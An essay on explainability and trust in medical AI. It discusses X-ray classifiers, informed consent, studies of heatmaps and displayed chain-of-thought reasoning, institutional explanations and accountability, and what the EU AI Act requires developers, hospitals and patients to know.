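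Vandenburgh is more concerned with systems that work exactly as their developers built them. In his example, taken from DeGrave and colleagues, a hospital trains a classifier to detect Covid-19 using images of infected patients from one public collection and images of uninfected patients from another. The classifier does very well in testing, partly because it has learned to tell the two collections apart by irrelevant features such as the space above the patient's shoulders. A doctor who relies on it may correctly believe that a patient has Covid. But the classifier might well have given the same output if that patient had stood in the same position with a different illness.

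A high accuracy score doesn't rule out this problem. Vandenburgh points out that if only 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever detects it will still be right most of the time. He compares accuracy scores to the evidence in a hypothetical court case about a bus crash. One company runs 80% of the city's buses, but that figure alone is not enough to hold the company liable, because it has no direct bearing on whose bus was in the crash.

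Vandenburgh concludes that a system is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, since people need knowledge before they can stop inquiring and act. But doctors often act before they know. A doctor who thinks that pneumonia is 70% likely may start antibiotics at once and order more tests in the meantime, because waiting would be more dangerous than an unnecessary course of pills. The doctor treats the classifier's output as evidence, so he needs to know how much weight to give it. Vandenburgh's argument is stronger when the output ends the inquiry, as when a clinic without a radiologist sends a patient home because the classifier found nothing.

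Neither version of the safety argument shows that the doctor must understand the mechanism. In Schmidt and colleagues' version, the doctor needs some way to tell that the system is malfunctioning or that its output is wrong. In Vandenburgh's, the doctor needs a system that relies on the right features and keeps working when conditions change. Examining the mechanism can reveal that the system relies on a bad feature, which is one reason he values interpretability. But a developer could also crop the X-rays in different ways and check whether the outputs change. Either method would help establish when the classifier fails, and someone other than the doctor could use it.

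### Reasons that an affected person can contest

Patients may object to even a medically correct decision because no one can tell them the reasons for it. This objection draws on public reason, an idea associated with the political philosopher John Rawls. According to this idea, those who exercise political power must justify their decisions with reasons that citizens can accept despite their different religions and philosophies. In a 2021 paper, Jocelyn Maclure argues that organizations should have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities.

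Maclure also answers the objection that human judgment is opaque too, arguing that institutions compensate for it. A judge's intuitions may be obscure even to her, but a court hears arguments, gives reasons and usually allows an appeal. Maclure thinks opaque AI has nothing comparable, because researchers can't translate a segment of code into reasons in ordinary language.

Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this argument fails on either reading. If justice requires decisions to rest on knowledge of how a tool works, much of ordinary medicine is unjust, since doctors have long prescribed aspirin, acetaminophen and lithium without understanding precisely how they work. Da Silva says public reason has never required such knowledge of medical tools, only good reasons for using them and opportunities to challenge those reasons.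 If justice instead requires reasons for *allowing* a tool, the requirement is sound but doesn't exclude opaque systems, because clinical trials, safety reviews and professional guidelines can supply those reasons.

Da Silva imagines an opaque tool that has met high standards in diverse populations and settings, including on data very unlike its training data. Its developers have agreed to extra audits whenever its performance falls outside a set range, which hasn't happened for a long time. Then an analysis suggests that the tool bases its recommendations on odd inputs. He would keep the tool on the market and treat the finding as a starting point for research. He claims only that lower-risk opaque tools are acceptable, and he wants regulators to demand stronger evidence than they do now.

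This is a good reply to the question of whether a hospital may use a classifier at all. It is less convincing when an AI system decides what one patient gets. Da Silva thinks opaque systems can meet Norman Daniels and James Sabin's widely used standard for rationing health care. The standard requires public decisions, relevant reasons that the people concerned can be expected to accept, opportunities for review and appeal, and regulation that guarantees all three. But a system might place a patient near the bottom of the waiting list for a follow-up scan. If the hospital can tell her only that the system did well in trials, she learns why the hospital uses it but not why she has to wait, and she has nothing specific to appeal against.

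To contest her place, she would need to know which facts about her the system used, whether they were correct and whether correcting them would make a difference. If her record wrongly lists her as a non-smoker, staff could correct it and run the system again without following its calculations. A patient can have a complaint about a ranking that is accurate on average, so the public-reason argument supports more than knowing when a system fails. It requires someone to be able to explain what a decision was based on, but not to understand the whole mechanism. That duty belongs to the hospital rather than to the patient or her doctor, whatever legal right to an explanation she may have.

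### What patients consent to

Patients regularly agree to procedures they couldn't carry out or fully explain. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, therefore look to informed consent for lessons about explaining AI. They trace the legal priority of patient autonomy in the United States to cases such as *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), in which a surgeon had permission to operate on a woman's right ear but operated on the left. Later in the century, courts also required that patients understand what their doctors tell them.

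As Menon and colleagues summarize the American Medical Association's guidance, a doctor should describe a treatment's risks and benefits in language a middle-school student could follow. She should also offer alternatives and invite questions, and the patient may refuse. None of this requires the patient to understand how the treatment works.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) mentions an argument by some ethicists that informed consent requires knowing the steps an AI system took to reach its output. Da Silva replies that existing norms don't require this for other treatments, and that such a rule would bar doctors from prescribing lithium. But he finds it plausible that doctors should tell patients when a system is opaque and pass on any odd results from audits.

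A doctor might suggest that a patient go home because a classifier found no sign of a collapsed lung. To make an informed choice, the patient should know that software helped to read her X-ray, whether a radiologist will also look at it, and what could happen if the result is wrong. She should also know how well the classifier does on patients like her. The pneumothorax classifier, for example, scored much higher on images with a chest drain than on those without. A patient who has not been treated yet has no drain, so the higher score would mislead her. Her doctor could explain when the system is more likely to fail by telling her that it is less dependable for people who haven't had treatment.

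Doctors' explanations aren't complete records of how they reached a diagnosis either. According to Menon and colleagues, doctors sometimes rely on intuition and afterwards justify the decision with a valid line of reasoning. They also give colleagues more detail than they give patients. Menon and colleagues recommend that AI developers likewise offer several targeted explanations instead of a single comprehensive one. They add that explaining a decision to people respects their dignity, so it can be valuable even if it doesn't change what they choose.

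Opaque systems can still deprive patients of understanding that consent doesn't require. *Data over dialogue* argues that such systems are likely to leave patients with less understanding of the reasons behind their doctors' recommendations, and to harm the doctor-patient relationship. How much understanding patients lose depends on the case. A radiologist can give a patient a reason by pointing to a white patch on the X-ray, even if no one can explain the classifier's output. But a doctor who passes on an unexplained estimate that a patient's cancer is likely to return may have no reason to give. The patient can still weigh the risks of treatment, but she and her doctor can't discuss why her own risk is high.

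### Do explanations help users catch errors?

A short decision tree needs no separate explanation, because a user can follow its questions. For a neural network, developers usually have to produce an explanation afterwards. The explanations users see mostly address inference opacity, which means that experts can't say why a given input leads to a given output. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses this term, following Anders Søgaard. Some of these explanations come from a simpler model that imitates the original, and others are heatmaps like those CheXNet produces.

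*Putting explainable AI in context* warns that these methods tend to make the user rely on one machine learning system to explain another, so she has to worry about the reliability of both. Heatmaps can also be ambiguous. If the bright area on an X-ray contains both a dense white patch and a chest drain, the radiologist can't tell which of them affected the output.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether users benefit from seeing how a model works. In a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features, such as the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw how the model weighted each feature, while others saw only its predictions. The models were otherwise practically the same.

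Participants who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its outputs, so by that measure they understood its mechanism. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, seemingly because they had too much information. The study's participants were paid online workers guessing apartment prices, though, and trained clinicians might do better.

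For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

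Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone or with heatmaps. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose or fell with each kind of help.

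| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps reduced the damage from the biased model by only about 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that heatmaps protect clinicians, but it doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

Taken at face value, the figures also imply that AI without heatmaps would lower clinicians' overall accuracy if it was biased for more than about a fifth of patients. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about a third, though the difference may be due to chance. The heatmaps gave clinicians some information about how the model worked, but on this evidence they did little to help clinicians recognize when the model was wrong.

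Results from other studies are mixed. Da Silva cites Tschandl and colleagues (2020), who found that people made more accurate judgments with an explainable neural network but risked performing worse than usual when the AI was faulty. He also cites Jacobs and colleagues (2021), who found that clinicians were more likely to follow inaccurate recommendations when these came with an explanation.

More recent experiments suggest that the effect depends on who receives the explanation. Lack and colleagues describe a study in which Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation for skin diagnoses, including some written by a language model. Lay participants showed more automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. Lack and colleagues also cite work by Gomez and colleagues (2025) on referrals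 for suspected glaucoma among the evidence that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice. The explanations did not necessarily help clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect.

A likely reason for the difference in the skin study is that physicians can compare an explanation with what they already know about rashes. Laypeople have little to compare it with, so a fluent explanation may give them another reason to agree with the system. But medical training doesn't always prevent this. In an earlier study that Lack and colleagues describe, some participants saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

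### When a chatbot shows its reasoning

Language models can provide what looks like an explanation with every answer. Many generate a chain of thought, which is text that comes before the final answer and often reads like someone working through a problem. Generating this text tends to make the answer more accurate because it lets the model do more computation. Some products show users the text, while others show a summary or a label such as "analyzing". Lack and colleagues point to studies in which the text did not reliably reflect the process that produced the answer.

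Lack and colleagues argue that displaying such text invites deference by making a system look like a thinker, and therefore like something to which people could delegate a judgment. Whether people do so depends on how competent they think the system is. They regard most other people as thinkers, but wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate the dose of a drug. Lack and colleagues suggest that AI also seems superior in competence because of a long-standing belief that machines are precise and objective. Users may then replace their own judgment with the system's output.

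The same impression can lead people to trust a system with tasks that no one has tested it on. When a person does well at one difficult task, others often assume that the person has a general ability. If a doctor makes the same assumption about a model that detects pneumonia, she may trust it to recognize rarer lung diseases too. Lack and colleagues call this mistake the fallacy of composition. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, she trusts the model with one contract because of evidence for another.

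Their argument is conceptual, and they did not run an experiment on displayed reasoning. The nearest evidence they cite is an experiment by Ding and colleagues (2025), who showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one citation or five. Participants trusted the answers more when there were citations, even if the researchers had picked them at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A random citation is not evidence that an answer is accurate, so the trust it added was unwarranted. However, people might respond differently to displayed reasoning than to citations.

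Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to explain their outputs to users. The evidence doesn't seem to justify that advice for everyone, because the experienced physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were fairly resilient. The advice makes more sense for a person at home who asks a chatbot about a cough and can't judge its medical claims.

Even an unfaithful chain of thought, one that doesn't reflect how the model produced its answer, can sometimes help a user catch a mistake. If it gives a patient's age as 45 when she is 54, the user has good reason to doubt the answer. This only works for details the user can check.

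A faithful explanation would not solve the problem either. Lack and colleagues note that a user may still accept a wrong answer when given an accurate explanation of how the system reached it. They treat identifying the cases a tool is likely to get wrong as a matter of measuring its performance, not explaining its outputs. A hospital could display a warning beside the classifier's output whenever an X-ray shows no chest drain, and the radiologist could act on it without knowing anything about neural networks. But someone would first have to think of comparing the classifier's performance on patients with and without drains, and sort enough images to do it.

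## Can an institution understand an AI on the user's behalf?

A busy radiologist has no time to sort thousands of X-rays by whether they show a chest drain, but her hospital's validation team can do it and tell her what they find. If she then trusts the classifier because of the team's opinion, she has what Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust by proxy.

### Trust by proxy

Trust by proxy can be warranted, but only if news of a change in the classifier's ability would reach the radiologist. If a software update makes the classifier worse, the team has to notice the fault and announce it, and the radiologist has to read the announcement. As an invented example, suppose the team notices nine in ten such faults and announces nine in ten of those, and she reads eight in ten announcements. Her trust would then fall as it should for about 65% of faults, and for the rest she would trust the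 classifier as much as before.

Jacovi and colleagues attach two caveats. One is that the expert doesn't necessarily trust the system herself, because trust requires risk and she may face none. She can examine the classifier as a teacher marks a student's work, and a mistake wouldn't put her own health at risk.

This matters when the team chooses how readily the classifier raises an alarm. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. At a sensitive setting, the classifier misses 5 of them and raises 180 false alarms. At a less sensitive one, it misses 15 and raises 45. The sensitive setting finds 10 more cases but raises 135 more false alarms, so it is better for anyone who thinks a missed pneumonia is more than 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that pays for the follow-up scans may judge this differently from a patient, and the team can't use statistics to settle which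 of them is right. The hospital can give its experts a stake by holding them accountable for faults they miss, but an expert who risks a reprimand still has less to lose than a patient who risks an untreated infection.

Jacovi and colleagues' account of trust in AI also doesn't address whether an expert deserves trust, which is a question about people. A novice can look at an expert's track record or interests, but few radiologists will investigate every statistician at their hospital. In practice, radiologists rely on the hospital to hire competent people and check their work.

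### What an institutional explanation contains

In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning argue that clinicians need an institutional explanation of a medical AI system. This explanation describes how people designed, tested and deployed the system, and gives its users reason to rely on it. They find two simpler alternatives insufficient, namely explaining each output and reporting an accuracy score.

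Their main example is a neural network that Caruana and colleagues discussed in 2015. It predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than the general population to die of pneumonia. Doctors know that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they thought the prediction was a mistake and largely ignored the system. London, the philosopher who compares AI systems to drugs, points out that the prediction was accurate. Patients with asthma survived more often because hospitals treated them sooner and more aggressively.

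A good accuracy score would not have cleared up the doctors' confusion, because the system would still have seemed to contradict medical knowledge. Theunissen and Browning doubt that a standard explanation of the output would have helped either. Such an explanation would have shown asthma as the main reason for the low risk, which was what puzzled the doctors. They needed to know that the network predicted outcomes for patients who receive the usual hospital care. A doctor who knows this won't send a patient with asthma home because of a low risk score.

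This may underrate explanations of single outputs. A doctor who sees only the score may never suspect a problem, but if she also sees that asthma lowered it, she at least knows what to ask the developer about. Someone at the developer or the hospital still has to be able to answer her.

A system that is accurate in the laboratory can also be much less accurate in the clinic. Google used sharp, well-lit and perfectly centered photographs to train a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, which is damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. The system was about 90% accurate, roughly as good as a person. In clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off-center. The system did far worse on them or couldn't read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

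Theunissen and Browning go further, drawing on a remark by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum about surgical consent forms. Patients accept the form because they already trust medicine, with its long training, licenses and peer oversight. Theunissen and Browning argue that scores and explanations likewise help clinicians only if the clinicians already have good grounds for trusting the institution behind the system. This seems too strong, because a hospital that tests a classifier on its own patients learns something about it even if it thinks poorly of the company that made it. But the radiologists then have to trust the hospital's testers, so they still depend on an institution.

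An institutional explanation should cover what the developer wanted the system to do, how clinicians shaped the design, and which patients and settings it suits. It should also admit what remains uncertain and state when someone will test the system again. For the X-ray classifier, with invented details, it might read as follows:

- The classifier helps radiologists decide which X-rays to read first. A radiologist still reads every image.
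- The developer trained it on images of adults from three teaching hospitals. Do not use it for children.
- Our validation team tested it on X-rays from this hospital. It found 95 of every 100 pneumonias overall, but only 84 of every 100 on images from the portable scanner. Covering the hospital code in the corner made almost no difference.
- Radiologists and patient representatives chose the sensitive setting together. Expect about 180 false alarms per 1,000 patients.
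- We have seen too few patients with rare lung diseases to know how well it works for them.
- The team repeats its tests every three months and after every software update. The head of the team answers questions and can switch the classifier off the same day.

A radiologist who has read this knows to check images from the portable scanner more carefully, and she can tell a patient whether anyone checks the software, though she still doesn't know how the network turns an image into a probability. Theunissen and Browning observe that doctors would defend their own reliability in much the same way. A dermatologist might say that she trained by looking at pictures under a supervisor and is most confident about certain conditions on certain types of skin.

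The promise to repeat the tests is important because reasons to rely on a system can become outdated. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although no one had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was arguably no riskier than relying on the alternatives, hearsay and unreviewed studies. Eight months later, the virus and the patients had changed and doctors knew much more about the disease. Theunissen and Browning argue that relying on the algorithm without independent testing was no longer adequate by then.

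### Who has to know what

An explanation for radiologists won't suit a patient or a regulator. Nyrup and Robinson (2022) build this into their definition of explainability in *Explanatory pragmatism*. In a given conversation, a system is explainable to the extent that a particular explainer can give a particular audience the information they need to draw certain conclusions about it. The purposes of the conversation determine which conclusions. Someone who complains that an AI is unexplainable should specify who needs the explanation and what for, what that person must be able to work out, what information this takes, and who should supply it.

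They apply the definition to a model that a hospital in Beijing has used to predict whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within 12 months. The model is a simple weighted combination of nine features, such as the patient's age and activity in particular brain areas. It was 88% accurate on data outside its training set, including patients at another hospital. Neuroscientists can understand it well enough to compare it with earlier research.

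Doctors deciding whether to introduce the model at a hospital with a different population are worse off, because they need to know whether the link between brain activity and recovery will hold there. Depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can all affect activity in one of the brain networks the model relies on, and neuroscientists don't know whether this would spoil its predictions. The doctors can follow every step of the calculation and still be unable to tell whether they should use it, because they lack knowledge about brains that no explanation of the model could give them.

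In other cases, clinicians need less explanation. Nyrup and Robinson describe a project by Sendak and colleagues to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians didn't want the model to interpret the cause of the sepsis, because they would have treated it the same way regardless. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was designed to support.

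According to Nyrup and Robinson, the philosopher Carlos Zednik starts from people's roles. He holds that a system's operators need to know *what* it does, meaning how it maps inputs to outputs, and that the people it makes decisions about need to know *why* its outputs are appropriate, meaning which correlations in the world make them a reliable guide. Nyrup and Robinson start instead from the purposes that the speakers in a debate have in mind, which may differ from what the audience wants. This makes it easier to see some disagreements, such as when a hospital thinks that patients only need to follow its advice but a patient thinks she should be able to challenge it. That disagreement is about ethics, and more facts about the classifier won't resolve it.

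Nyrup and Robinson judge explanations relative to a purpose, and they accept that a false explanation could therefore be a good one. If the only purpose were to help a coma patient's relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, astrology could provide a good explanation for relatives who believe in it. But they add that truth is usually one of the purposes, and that critics can object to a purpose that leaves it out as paternalistic and potentially manipulative. Truth also needs to be one of the purposes of institutional explanations, because Theunissen and Browning want these to ease professionals' doubts. If an explanation would ease those doubts equally well when the classifier was bad, the resulting trust is unwarranted.

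The table applies Nyrup and Robinson's approach to the six parties who have a part in the X-ray classifier.

| Party | What they have to decide | What they must know | What they can leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person (patient) | Whether to accept the advice, ask for another opinion or complain | That software helped to read her X-ray, how dependable it is for people like her, and whom to ask | How to read X-rays and test software |
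| User (radiologist) | How much weight to give this output | What the score means, and which patients and images the classifier does badly on | How the team measured its error rates |
| Deployer (hospital) | Whether to use the classifier here, and when to stop | How it performs on local patients and scanners, and who would notice a fault | How the developer trained it, apart from what bears on local use |
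| Outside evaluator | Whether the developer's and hospital's claims are true | Where the training and test images came from, and which faults the tests could have detected | The care of individual patients |
| Regulator | Whether the developer may sell it, and for what use | Whether the evidence covers that use, how much harm errors would do, and whether the evaluators are competent and independent | Rerunning every test |
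| Developer | How to build, correct and describe it | What the training data contain, where the classifier is known to fail, what each update changes, and how clinics use it | The diagnosis of individual patients |

None of these parties has to know how the network computed a particular probability, though a developer who did know might find faults that the tests had missed. Some of them need to be able to question a particular output. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) uses "epistemic access" to mean a user's practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output, and notes that citations alone don't provide it. A general account of the classifier's tests doesn't provide it either. A radiologist who doubts an output can look at the X-ray again, but her patient has to ask someone else to look.

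*Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI* sets the demanding standard that every relevant party should be able to inspect the values behind a system at each stage, from design to assessment. Not everyone has to carry out an inspection. A patient may never read the developer's records, but she benefits if an outside evaluator can, because the developer then has a reason to keep them accurate.

### People who don't know they are relying on AI

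The patient's row in the table assumes that someone has told her about the classifier. Knowles and Richards (2021, *The Sanction of Authority*) point out that members of the public often encounter AI without realizing it, and can't assess it when they do. Even a very well-informed person couldn't keep up with every system that affects her. They conclude that the public can trust or distrust AI only as a whole, which they call "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules for AI and the resources for enforcing them, not the companies that make or use it.

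Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards describe how people decide whether to trust an arrangement of this kind. They recognize symbols, such as a doctor's white coat. They also see whether rule-breakers are penalized, and whether the people in charge have enough power to act but are subject to checks themselves. On this view, public distrust of AI has little to do with not understanding how it works, so explaining it won't help much. The remedy is regulation that people can see working, including documents about AI systems that outsiders can audit.

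Theunissen and Browning's clinician reads about one system and can ask questions about it. In Knowles and Richards's account, a member of the public needs only to see that other people ask such questions and that the answers have consequences. But visible enforcement is a poor guide to how well enforcement works, since an agency might publicize a few fines and never examine how companies test their classifiers. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* discusses the work of Wilson and van der Velden, who insist that public trust in AI should be appropriate, not blind. Trust based on enforcement would be appropriate only if the agency were more likely to penalize bad systems than good ones.

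### If the institution doesn't deserve trust

A hospital's account of how a system was designed and tested is of little use to someone who has good reason to doubt the hospital. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) discusses patients in this position. One example is NarxCare, which estimates how likely a patient is to misuse opioid painkillers. Patients have no effective way to clear their records or find out what gave them a high score. Clinicians often believe such a system over a patient's own account of her pain.

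De Proost and Pozzi start from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust between individuals. In this account, we trust a person to do something when we believe she has a commitment to do it and rely on her to do it. We distrust her when we believe she has the commitment but don't rely on her to meet it. De Proost and Pozzi extend this account to institutions with two changes. People may distrust a hospital but still rely on it because they have nowhere else to go. They may also distrust it because it does not seem committed to treating people like them properly, although it should be.

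So a hospital can't take a full waiting room as a sign that patients trust it, and it shouldn't assume that people who distrust it are mistaken. De Proost and Pozzi cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that US hospitals widely used to allocate care to patients with complex conditions. The algorithm referred Black patients considerably less often than white patients. De Proost and Pozzi also quote Ruha Benjamin's response that the issue is the medical industry's lack of trustworthiness, not Black patients' lack of trust. The definitions that Jacovi and colleagues give also allow for justified distrust, since they count distrust as warranted when it is caused by a system's inability to keep a contract.

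De Proost and Pozzi want hospitals to change themselves rather than patients' attitudes, starting by acknowledging past wrongs. A hospital could also let an outside evaluator choose the test images, publish the classifier's error rates for different groups, and allow patients to correct their records. These measures answer the part of the objection that concerns the classifier, because patients would no longer depend on the hospital's word. But a patient whose doctors have dismissed her pain before may accept that the classifier is accurate and still doubt that the hospital will act on the result. No test of the classifier could remove that doubt, because it is about a different contract.

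### If no one can put the knowledge together

An institution can have all the knowledge it needs and still fail to use it. Suppose the validation team knows that the classifier goes wrong if the hospital code moves to another corner of the image, and a technician knows that tonight's scanner update will move it. If they never speak, the classifier will fail tomorrow, even though both are competent and honest. Google's retina system may have had a similar gap, since its developers could see the training photographs and the nurses could see their own.

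Carel and Kidd (2021), in *Institutional Opacity, Epistemic Vulnerability, and Institutional Testimonial Justice*, use the term "institutional opacity" for the general tendency of large, complex institutions to become harder to assess and understand. De Proost and Pozzi add that AI makes this worse by involving more parties in designing, buying and using a hospital's tools. Periodic reorganizations, which change who is responsible for what, also contribute.

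Nyrup and Robinson's view of understanding helps to explain what has gone wrong in such cases. They describe someone who has learned many facts about computers from a textbook but can't use them to work out why a computer has stopped, and they would hesitate to say that this person understands computers. The same standard seems right for institutions. A hospital understands its classifier on the radiologist's behalf if its staff can combine what they know in time to prevent or correct a mistake. If the two facts about the hospital code stay in separate departments, the hospital doesn't understand the classifier in this sense, however many experts it employs.

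Hospitals can assign staff to combine what different people know about a model. In the sepsis project, two specially trained nurses continuously monitored the model and translated its outputs into actions for the specialists treating each patient. This took both formal knowledge of the model and clinical experience of working with it, so a hospital that depends on two such nurses needs a plan for when they leave. Theunissen and Browning similarly want engineers and clinicians to work together on site, because many problems are likely to appear only once a system is in use. A hospital can fix the problem of scattered knowledge by reorganizing the work, but that can't supply knowledge nobody has, such as how depression affects the predictions about brain injuries.

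### If the person who answers for the system doesn't understand it

A hospital director signs the contract for the classifier, a radiologist signs the report, and an engineer at the developer knows which patients are missing from the training data. If the classifier misses a patient's pneumonia and she goes home untreated, she will probably complain about the radiologist, who may know the least of the three about why the classifier failed.

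Theunissen and Browning tell an anecdote about a friend whose cancer had been removed after grueling chemotherapy. Her doctors recommended another round because a machine learning system predicted that it would make a recurrence much less likely. They were responsible for this advice but couldn't defend it, because they couldn't tell her how developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for, what factors it had considered or when anyone had last evaluated it. They still pressed her to accept, while she was also weighing how miserable the treatment would make her.

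The system can't take over that responsibility. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting a claim is an action, and that only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons. If people can't hold a machine responsible for what it does, they also can't hold it responsible for whether its outputs are worth believing. So a human has to take responsibility for the claim that the patient needs more treatment. Koskinen (2024) argues that the developers of an opaque system can't take responsibility for how it processes information. *Living with Uncertainty* replies that they can, and adds that even research done entirely by humans leaves some uncertainty about its conclusions.

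The objection is weaker if hospitals separate responsibility for an output from responsibility for the decision to rely on it. The cancer doctors may have been unable to explain the prediction, but they could have found out when the system was last tested and on which cancers, if their hospital had kept that information. A hospital director who couldn't run the tests can still be held responsible for whether the validation team had enough staff and the authority to switch the classifier off. It would be unfair to blame the radiologist for a fault that could be found only by comparing thousands of images.

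De Proost and Pozzi recommend that patients hold the organization accountable rather than the individuals who act for it, because so many people may have contributed to a mistake that no one seems responsible for it. This suits patients, who need one place to complain and can't find out which employee failed to warn another. The hospital still has to decide in advance who must act on which warning, so that, for example, the technician knows to call the validation team before the next scanner update.

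## What do laws and audits require each party to know?

Lawmakers have begun to assign these duties. The most detailed attempt is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are of two kinds. The first kind are products, or safety parts of products, covered by older EU safety laws, such as the one on medical devices. The second kind serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring or deciding who gets public benefits. A chest X-ray classifier sold as a medical device would normally belong to the first kind. The Act calls the classifier's developer the "provider" and the hospital that uses it the "deployer".

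The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed many of these duties but largely preserved the articles on what developers, hospitals and human overseers must know.

### What developers must tell hospitals

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It also lists what the instructions for use must contain, and most of the list concerns the system's limits and performance rather than its mechanism. The developer has to state what the system is for, how accurate it was in testing and which known or foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, the developer also has to report how well it works for particular groups of people. Information that helps to explain an output is required only "where applicable", so a developer whose classifier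 can't provide any seems not to have to include it.

These instructions would contain much of what Theunissen and Browning want from an institutional explanation. A radiologist could learn from them that a pneumothorax classifier does much worse on images without a chest drain, if the developer had compared the two groups. If it hadn't, its duty to disclose the problem would depend on whether the problem was foreseeable. Article 10 makes ignorance a weaker excuse because it requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, but a developer could do this conscientiously and still not think to check for chest drains.

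Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it is in use. The developer must enable them to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its outputs correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. The article doesn't require them to follow the system's calculations, though it mentions interpretation tools as an aid. Heatmaps are one such tool, and in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues they did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. A developer that relied on heatmaps to meet Article 14 might therefore not help radiologists catch errors.

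Article 26 then requires the hospital to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a radiologist who recognizes a bad output can't protect the patient if she needs a manager's permission to ignore it. The hospital must also follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If there is reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, the hospital must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities. This doesn't ensure that a warning from one hospital reaches radiologists at another.

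The Act reserves the most detailed inspection of an AI system for a professional assessor. Before a company can sell a medical device that carries more than minor risk, it usually needs approval from a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated to assess products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, applies inspection powers from the Act's Annex VII to AI systems in such products. Under these powers, the notified body can see the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if the developer's don't satisfy it. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it can also examine the trained model and its parameters, the numbers set during training. By contrast, developers assess most Annex III systems themselves.

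### What affected people can ask

A patient can't inspect the model or its instructions, but she may want to know whether software helped make a decision about her. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

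Both rules cover only the uses listed in Annex III. If the X-ray classifier is high-risk only because it is a medical device, the AI Act gives the patient neither the notice nor the explanation, although other laws may oblige her doctor to inform her. Annex III does list systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, so a patient ranked least urgent could claim both. This difference is hard to justify by what patients need to know, since a missed pneumonia can harm a person as much as a long wait.

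Article 86 can be read as meeting the demand that the public-reason argument supports. If a system ranks a patient as less urgent because her record wrongly lists her as a non-smoker, her smoking status is plausibly a main element of the decision, so the hospital would have to tell her about it. It would be a stretch to count how a neural network combined her smoking status with her age as a main element too. The hospital has to give the explanation, but it may not know which facts made a difference unless the developer has told it or its own staff have tried changing them.

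### Models that other companies build on

Many AI products run on a model that another company trained, such as the language model behind a chatbot. The Act calls such models general-purpose AI models. Article 53 requires their developers to give companies that build on a model "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of it. Developers must also keep a fuller technical file for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

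That file covers the model's training and testing, and its evaluation results. Under Annex XI, it must also describe the model's architecture (the design of the network), the reasons for key design choices and what the developer designed the model to optimize for. It should also include the "relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Of all these provisions, this one comes closest to requiring an explanation of how the model works. But a developer can answer most of it from design records, without knowing how the trained model arrives at a particular answer, and "as applicable" gives the developer discretion over the rest.

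Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer has to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, try to provoke dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties concern what the model does and how to prevent harm, so a developer could in principle comply without explaining the behavior it observed.

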